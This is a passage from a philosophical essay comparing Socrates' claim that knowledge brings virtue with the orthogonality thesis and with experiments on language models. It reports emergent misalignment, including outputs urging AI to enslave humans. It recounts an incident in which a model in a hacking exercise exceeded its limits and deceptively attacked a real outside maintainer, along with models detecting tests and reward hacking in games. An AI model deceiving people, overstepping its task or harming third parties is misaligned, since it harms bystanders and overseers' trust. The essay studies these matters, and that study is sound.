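2. The agent never acquires those beliefs, because even very great intelligence does not guarantee them.
3. The agent's mind is so alien that it contains nothing like our beliefs and desires, so no rule about how beliefs affect desires applies to it.

Bostrom says something similar about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must act on them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. He compares such an agent to a man invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man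 could still be excellent at planning, for example at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

These replies protect the orthogonality thesis well, but they also narrow it. If some kind of understanding would make an agent good, Bostrom can say it isn't part of what he means by intelligence.

### Whether anyone could build such a machine

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the slightly narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complicated for the agent to handle and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. In his sense of "goal", a machine that ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions has ice cream among its goals, whether or not it feels anything.

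His argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine an agent that has AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal *G*, and that sets out to design an ordinary machine to achieve *G* in our world. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have goal *G* has to say that this agent must fail, which would be surprising. They also have to say that a determined human society would fail even with a million years to work on such a machine, and that no process of training or evolution could ever produce one.

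Armstrong then asks what kinds of intelligent machines people could build, assuming they can build any. Human goals already vary enormously, and a machine could copy any of them. People will also do almost anything at gunpoint, without becoming less intelligent. A designer could build the same threat into one machine, with an intelligent part that tries to avoid deletion and a much simpler part that counts paperclips and threatens to delete the intelligent part.

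His best argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately predicts the results of possible actions. A less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips could ask the oracle which of its options would produce the most, and then do it. Together, the two machines would be a superintelligent system with paperclips as its goal. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis therefore has to deny that anyone could build an oracle. They could reply that a truly intelligent oracle would ask what the answers were for and refuse to help. But accurate predictions, such as those in a tide table, don't usually depend on who will use them.

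Armstrong also considers the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals, whatever their designers intended. He argues that the designers would have strong reasons to prevent this. So would a machine that was improving itself, since it would be less likely to achieve its present goals if it stopped pursuing them. He admits that his arguments do not prove the orthogonality thesis for machines we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

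### Socrates' premises applied to machines

Socrates' argument that whoever knows enough acts justly had four premises. The table applies them to a machine.

| Socratic premise | What it would mean for a machine | Relation to the orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge that makes people virtuous is knowledge of good and bad | Skill at planning would not be enough to make the machine good | Agrees with it |
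| Everyone wants what is really good for them | The machine's final goal would be its own good | Conflicts with it if "everyone" includes all possible agents |
| Acting justly is always better for the agent | The machine would be worse off if it harmed people | Neither supports nor contradicts it |
| No passion or appetite overrides this knowledge | No other drive could make the machine act against what it knew to be good | Rules out the first of Bostrom's three possibilities |

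Socrates and Bostrom can both be right, because Socrates is talking about knowledge of good and bad, while Bostrom is talking about skill at reaching goals. Socrates separates the two when he dreams of a city whose doctors and pilots are experts but may not make anyone happy.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which is used to pursue an accepted goal, from wisdom, which is used to question whether the goal is worth pursuing. It rejects the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data, and points out that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom.

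To get a contradiction, one has to add that intelligence eventually brings the relevant knowledge with it, and that Socrates' premises hold for machines as well as people:

1. Every sufficiently intelligent agent knows what is good and bad.
2. Every possible agent that knows what is good and bad acts justly.
3. An agent that wanted only paperclips would act unjustly whenever this produced more of them.
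4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent wants only paperclips.

Socrates doesn't assert either of the first two steps. His examples of expert doctors and pilots are a reason to doubt that intelligence brings knowledge of the good. His argument in the *Meno* that nobody wants bad things is about human nature.

The premise that everyone wants their own good would by itself refute Bostrom if it covered every possible agent, since all agents would then have the same kind of final goal. But this would be little comfort without the further claim about knowledge, because a machine that mistakenly thought its own good consisted in paperclips would make just as many as one that wanted them for their own sake.

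### What would be good for a machine that wants only paperclips

The simplest answer is that an agent's good is getting what it ultimately wants. Paperclips would then be good for the paperclip machine, and it would trivially want its own good. But justice would often be bad for it, because each person it spared would mean fewer paperclips. Socrates would also reject this answer, since he tells Polus that tyrants who do whatever they think best may still fail to get what is good for them.

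Pleasure is another candidate, the one Socrates uses in the *Protagoras*. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports Pearce's claim that pleasure and pain reveal what has value. If he is right, any advanced machine that could examine its own pleasure and pain would discover the moral facts. This works only for machines that have feelings, and even they might learn that their own pain is bad without caring about anyone else's.

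A biological answer would be that an agent's good is whatever helps it survive. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that value begins with living things, because they must keep maintaining and repairing themselves or die. Food is good for an animal and poison is bad for it, whether or not the animal thinks so. Heylighen thinks that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such stake, since they produce text for people and do not have to keep themselves alive. According to Bostrom, a paperclip machine would usually try to survive, but only because it could then make more paperclips. It would presumably turn itself into paperclips once it had used up everything else.

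The philosopher Michael Smith offers a standard that applies to agents as such, although he is not writing about machines. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that perfectly rational people would all end up wanting the same things for their own sake. He gives up that argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). There he imagines two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and the other not, who consider each other's premises carefully and still disagree. He could not say which of them had started from credible premises without already knowing what is worth wanting.

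Smith now starts from the idea that some kinds of things have built-in standards. A parasite can be better or worse at living off a host, and an agent can likewise be better or worse at doing what it has reason to do. An agent does this more reliably if other agents and its own later self don't get in the way. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would want everyone to have the abilities they need to get what they want, and would also want not to interfere with anyone.

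If this is right, the paperclip machine is a defective agent, but it does not follow that the defect is bad *for* the machine. A soldier may be a better soldier for staying at a post where he is certain to die, but this doesn't make dying good for him. The machine could also try to become so powerful that nobody could interfere with it. Smith answers that power is fragile protection, because others could easily have turned out to be stronger. That is a good reason for most of us to prefer cooperation, but a machine that was already far stronger than everyone else might see little risk.

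Socrates would probably say that injustice damages the soul as disease damages the body. But it is hard to see how injustice would damage a machine that still plans perfectly. Perhaps nothing is good or bad for such a machine, any more than for a thermostat. If so, the machine is a counterexample to the premise that every agent wants its own good, because it wants something but has no good of its own.

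### Whether intelligence includes reconsidering goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for the kind of intelligence Bostrom defines, but object to its use in the usual argument that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that such machines would escape our control. They say the claim is plausible because we imagine machines with *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. Human intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that it would be nicer to let the child win, or remember something more important and stop playing.

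Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In stories about dangerous machines, such a program could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing all humans, but it could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary. In their view, a program that considers only the board threatens no one, and one that can think about banks and murder should also be able to think about its goals.

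Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider the thought that killing everyone would be worse than not doing so, but might not accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "worse" just means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is worse is also false, other things being equal, and an intelligent machine will see that.

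The machine also needs some standard for comparing goals. Suppose the paperclip machine evaluates switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it will choose the option that leads to more of them, which will nearly always be to keep its current goal. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity.

There are exceptions, because a machine can sometimes serve its current goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures the paperclip machine and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as large as a mountain, if it will change its goal to preserving ecosystems. Otherwise, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The paperclip machine agrees to the change for the sake of paperclips.

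In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) makes the same point in terms of ability and motive. A superintelligent machine might be the best in the world at answering the question "What ought I to do?" and might write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its conclusions. It could reconsider that goal, but it would have no reason to change it.

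Human beings seem to change their final goals, so defenders of the orthogonality thesis have to explain why machines would be different. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This isn't very convincing, since people go on hunger strike for causes they took up as adults. His other suggestion, that human beings and machines may differ in this way, is better. Häggström thinks that we try out different goals partly because we do not know clearly what we want. He also admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular. It assumes that a superintelligent machine could have a fixed final goal, which is part of what they are arguing about.

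### Unclear goals and moral learning

If people reconsider their goals because the goals are unclear, machines might have to do so too. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is very unclear. It leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

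This is puzzling, because learning requires a standard of success. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen's answer is that the standard is coherence, or how well the machine's possible goals, plans and beliefs fit together. Coherence can guide reasoning without being a goal itself. He then argues roughly as follows:

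1. A machine with a complex final goal has to learn it by looking for coherence.
2. A coherent agent takes account of the goals of its future selves.
3. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants.
4. Looking backwards, there is no sharp line between the machine and the designers who gave it its purpose. It should therefore ask why they wanted paperclips, and it will find that they wanted useful ones.
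5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either.
6. Making one's own goals cohere with everyone else's is ethical reasoning, or something very close to it.

Socrates also examines people by looking for conflicts among their beliefs, so he might have liked this argument. But steps 4 and 5 are weak. Day and night are different even though there is no sharp line between them. A machine could also understand its designers' purposes without sharing them. Natural selection gave us sexual desire because it leads to children, and people who know this still use contraception.

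Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that someone could coherently want as much suffering in the world as possible. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the shape, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

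Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to morally important facts may have a common root. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the two kinds of learning depend on each other, machines that became intelligent would normally become morally sensitive too, and removing this sensitivity without making them less intelligent would be hard. Railton does not say that an intelligent but immoral machine is impossible.

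Dung gives Railton the same answer as Müller and Cannon, that moral understanding is not moral motivation. This answer is a little hasty, because "responding" to someone's pain might mean being moved by it as well as noticing it. If it does, Railton needs evidence that *caring* about people helps an agent learn other things. Facts about psychopaths may be evidence only of how these abilities happen to develop together in human brains.

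Dung says critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs certain goals to acquire certain abilities. He thinks the usual way of training machines suggests that it doesn't. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to score as high as possible on a measure its designers choose, and much the same method works for very different measures. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles collecting points forever, because this scored better than playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle the whole range of real-world problems whatever measure it was trained on. If it couldn't, Railton might still be right.

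### Moral truths that motivate

Häggström states three conditions that would together make a superintelligent machine act morally:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Knowable moral truth*: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- *Internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths acts on them.

He calls this combination a "tall order" and doubts that it holds. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful about realism. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and machines have a decent chance of agreeing about them. But two people can agree on every theorem in a textbook and still want completely different things, so agreement is not enough without something like internalism.

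Even if all three conditions hold, the machine might not be safe for us. *Against Coercion* notes that it would follow the moral truth whether or not its designers liked it. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*: if the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might rearrange all available matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

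Dung cites figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show that realism and internalism are both fairly popular. These are the answers of metaethicists, who specialize in questions about the nature of morality:

| View | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
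| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung says realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

Internalism also has stronger and weaker versions. On the strong version that Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must be motivated to do it. Many internalists claim this only of people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even the strong version requires only some motivation. A driver who thinks she ought to keep to the speed limit may be slightly motivated to do so and still drive much too fast. Häggström's condition is stronger because it requires the agent to act. Like Socrates, he needs the further premise that nothing else overrides the knowledge.

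Dung's main reply concerns the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and does not care about it. An example would be a professor of ethics who always gives excellent moral advice and never feels any inclination to follow it. Externalists say that such a person refutes internalism. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that these people make genuine moral judgements. Perhaps the professor says "wrong" only in the sense of "what other people call wrong", as an atheist might tell tourists which objects in a temple are sacred.

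Internalism is therefore a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not imply that the professor's behaviour will improve. Dung applies this to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that such a machine is possible and would say only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

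Häggström's three conditions would still guarantee a moral machine, but Dung's reply makes it much harder to believe that moral truth is knowable in the required sense. A very intelligent machine could surely learn to answer moral questions correctly, but if knowing moral truths also requires caring about them, correct answers do not show that it knows them. Socrates faces the same problem with the man who says "I really shouldn't" while pouring another drink. Requiring more of knowledge in this way leaves less reason to expect that intelligence alone will provide it.

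### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which kinds of agent are possible, and it is very little evidence of which kinds are likely. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack nearly always comes sorted by suit. Armstrong says that the people who build intelligent machines will aim at a narrow range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to make the machines good.

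*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis cautiously, to argue that training a very capable system does not *guarantee* that it will care about human welfare or what is morally best. Before we put such a system to use, then, we should not be extremely confident that its goals are harmless. This seems right, and it leaves room for other evidence about a machine's goals, such as how its makers trained it.

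Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a position between the extremes. We can think of a machine's final goal as changing over time until it settles. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the true morality if Häggström's three conditions hold. There might instead be a moderate number of goals on which it can settle, some much better for us than others, and designers would then have to start the machine near a good one.

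In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human-like values. Language models have made this less obvious, because they learn from human writing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the assumption that a superintelligent machine would have only a primitive understanding of morality or human instructions. According to the paper, today's language models already show considerable moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded request. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine destroys the world by taking an order too literally, but not to the possibility that a machine understands the order and has a different goal. The paper accepts that a system's goals may go somewhat wrong in new situations, and that this may be difficult to detect.

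Heylighen goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all. They learn values along with facts from text, since most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not write "OK". If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material.

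He also argues that every intelligent agent needs such values. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to compare 30<sup>60</sup> sequences, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, to examine every possible game. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Heylighen concludes that an agent needs a large and varied set of values to judge what is relevant, and that a machine devoted to a single goal would never finish thinking.

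But chess programs beat every human player, and they are built only to win. They do it by concentrating on the moves most likely to matter for winning, without taking any other values into account. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts work only in a narrow field. Still, he has shown only that an intelligent agent must be able to ignore most possibilities, not that it must share our values to do so.

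His argument from training is stronger. A system that learns by imitating human writing is more likely to end up with something like human values than a system whose goals someone picked at random. But human writing contains plenty of detailed advice on fraud and murder, and companies usually train their models further with reinforcement learning, which can change how the models behave.

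## Moral knowledge and conduct in language models

Heylighen's claim that language models absorb values along with facts can be partly tested by experiment. Researchers can retrain a copy of a model on one narrow habit and see what else changes, or put it in the same situation hundreds of times with a few facts altered, which nobody can do with a person. Some of these experiments provide evidence about whether traits, good or bad, come together, and others about whether a model that gives the right moral answers also acts on them.

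### Whether one bad habit brings others

If the virtues are inseparable, anyone who loses one loses them all. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which a user wants help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

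The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. About 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's. For the more recent GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

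The flawed code can't be the whole cause, because the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters. Similarly, opening a lock gives us reason to distrust a burglar but not a locksmith teaching a class.

In another experiment, the training examples contained only sequences of numbers. A model instructed to be "evil and misaligned" had generated them, and they often included numbers like 666 and 911. The researchers removed the instructions before training, but the new model still gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

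These results fall well short of inseparability. Only about one in five of the retrained GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, whereas Socrates' claim allows no exceptions. Betley and colleagues also compared their models with others fine-tuned to go along with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the wider misbehaviour, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit requests for harm. A model can apparently have either failing without the other, which is closer to what Protagoras said about people.

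### Whether one good habit brings others

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, ran the experiment in the other direction. They trained Mistral 7B, a small model, only to be helpful, then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples showed ordinary helpfulness, and half showed good responses to one kind of bad request, involving either harassment or illegal acts. They also filtered out overlaps between topics so that, for instance, the harassment examples did not involve weapons and the examples about illegal acts did not involve misinformation.

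The copies did significantly better than the helpful-only model on a broad safety test, and also on the categories missing from their training. But the test covers only one sort of good behaviour, responding well to people who want help with something harmful, so doing better on the missing categories doesn't show that the copies acquired a second virtue.

The good responses came from four constitutions, which are sets of written principles. One was consequentialist, one was Kantian, one was based on Aristotle's virtues, and one required the model to defer to humans. Training on a narrow set of examples improved safety more widely under all four, though not equally. The copies also picked up the outlook behind their examples, so that one trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones.

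The improvement is hard to explain by knowledge of good and bad, because each of the four outlooks spread even though they contradict one another and so can't all be knowledge. A Socratic could answer that the outlooks agree about harassment and weapons, and that the models learned what they agree on. That may be right, but this shared knowledge is much smaller than the knowledge Socrates had in mind.

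### How models represent moral categories

Researchers can also look for unity inside a model. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took six categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, Reblitz-Richardson applied a simple statistical procedure to 32 pairs of sentences to find the direction in this space that best separates sentences about the category from similar but morally neutral ones.

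The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would be near 1 if the models had only a general sense that a text was about morality, and near 0 if the six moral categories had nothing in common. The average was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for a matching set of non-moral concepts. The moral categories therefore overlap somewhat but remain mostly distinct.

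These possibilities resemble Socrates' options, with a cosine of 1 corresponding to one thing with several names, 0 to the parts of a face, and 0.26 to a common core. The comparison is limited because the procedure detects what a sentence is about, and telling subjects apart doesn't require good character. A model has to distinguish betrayal from cruelty to predict how a story will continue, but a crime novelist of good or bad character can make the same distinction. Reblitz-Richardson also allows that the shared part may reflect how emotional the sentences are rather than anything specifically moral. The six categories include neither courage nor wisdom, the two virtues that Socrates and Protagoras argued about longest.

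### A shared cause that is not knowledge

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by *personas*. Models first learn from text by and about many kinds of people, which teaches them to imitate many kinds of character. According to the "persona selection model" that Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test, later training mostly picks out one of these characters and refines it. Someone who slips flawed code to a trusting user is probably malicious, so on this view, training a model to do this would make it more likely to play a malicious character in other situations too.

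*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. It compares models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identifies patterns that correspond to badly behaved characters, most importantly a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. A little fine-tuning on harmless examples also reversed the misalignment, even if the examples had nothing to do with good behaviour.

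Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four models whose inner workings are public. Strengthening a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

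If this is right, a model's bad traits appear together because they belong to one role. An actor can play Iago on Friday and the honest, loyal and modest Horatio on Saturday without learning anything about honesty in between. The reversal also counts against explaining the traits by a loss of knowledge. If training on insecure code had destroyed what the model knew about good and bad, a few harmless examples on an unrelated subject should not have restored it. More likely, the model had the information all along but did not use it in the role it was playing.

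The villain stories are also a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about human character. A model may connect cruelty with dishonesty because writers tend to give their villains both, which would be evidence of how people *imagine* character. Fictional villains are often brave and clever too, so a model that had learned from them might well combine courage with injustice, as Protagoras thought many men do, but none of these experiments tested for that combination.

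Costa and Vicente offer a rival explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They think that training on insecure code damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of various characters. After this training, the models' consistency in playing a given character fell by 65% on average. With no character to play, they tended to give answers near the top of the scale, unlike the original models when they played toxic characters.

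On this account, a model loses an actor's ability to play different characters. Losing an ability sounds more like Socrates' view that bad conduct comes from ignorance, but people who can play only one character are morally no worse for it, provided that character is good.

### Whether models act on the answers they give

Models can produce good moral answers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and compared their lists with those of professional philosophers. Across 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Mistral 7B, the small model that Del Pinal and colleagues had to train to respond well to harmful requests, captured 85.7%. Models covered less when they discussed the dilemmas in their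 own way, so they did not use everything they could list.

An accident led to a more direct test of whether such knowledge guides conduct. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model used deception to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted.

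During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack, this time with simulated consequences. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

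With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The model's conduct therefore changed greatly in response to a plain prohibition, but not in response to the facts about whom it would harm. This matters for the Socratic thesis because obeying an order is not the same as acting on knowledge of good and bad.

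Other models showed a similar gap, although it depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would attack an outsider:

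| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
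| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted the attack in any run. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed one and held back mainly because of practical obstacles it had met or expected, and Aristotle would not call restraint of that kind justice. The good results of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more readily than it would have in a real exercise, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

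### Whether correct answers are knowledge

Socrates could accept all these results and still deny that Mythos 5 *knew* the attack was wrong. He expects people who know something to be able to give reasons for it and not to change their minds when things look different. Mythos 5 did poorly on both. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated, citing things that are equally true of real programmers, such as using AI tools. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

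The model's answers also changed as it worked. In the 25 trials with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it a question about the maintainer after every step. The further it got with the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. This is somewhat like a man who knows the day before a party that he shouldn't drink, but once there thinks drinking is a good idea.

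However, this explanation seems to reverse Socrates' order of cause and effect. In the *Protagoras*, people act badly because they have misjudged what is good. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 misjudged the situation *because* doing so allowed it to finish its task, and that its training had favoured such reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning, though they say their evidence about its cause is indirect. On Brickhouse and Smith's reading, Socrates thinks that appetites make whatever they aim at seem beneficial. That view could explain the model's behaviour better than the comparison of wrongdoing to a mistake in measurement.

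Among the runs in which models attacked, only 11% to 57% contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, depending on the model. Aristotle's comparison with a drunk man reciting Empedocles fits the other runs well. The model could give the right answer when asked, but nothing in the task prompted it to. Because the questions and the attacks were mostly in separate runs, the results don't show that the model was aware of the harm when it attacked.

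The Socratic reply can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand what counts as knowledge, without mentioning conduct. They might require a model to give the right answer at every step of a task, however the researchers phrase the question, and to support it with valid reasons. If models that passed still attacked, that would count against the claim that knowledge guarantees good conduct, and if they hardly ever attacked, that would be some evidence for it. Nobody has yet sorted the runs this way. But if a defender treats any attack as proof that the model didn't know, no experiment could count against the claim. McDowell risks the same problem when he says that the confidence trickster doesn't fully know what kindness requires.

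A model that passed the test and still attacked would not refute Socrates' thesis about people. He assumes that everyone wants what is good for them and that injustice harms the person who commits it, and these premises may not hold for language models.

### Why people expect intelligent machines to be good

*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants, of how people judge a machine's character. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models and then read about a breakthrough that had rapidly improved either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral as well.

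Across the studies, people inferred from a machine's intelligence that it would be competent at moral questions and that it would be *motivated* to act morally. The first inference is reasonable enough, given how well models can list moral considerations. The second is roughly the inference Socrates made, and it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett mention both Socrates and the thesis.

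Myers and Everett also point out that people who infer good moral judgment from a model's intelligence may often be right, but for the wrong reason. More capable models do tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to companies' safety training. Someone who attributes it to intelligence would also trust a capable model whose makers had skipped that training.

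The participants were not simply complacent, though. Those who read about the leap in intelligence also rated the AI as more dangerous.
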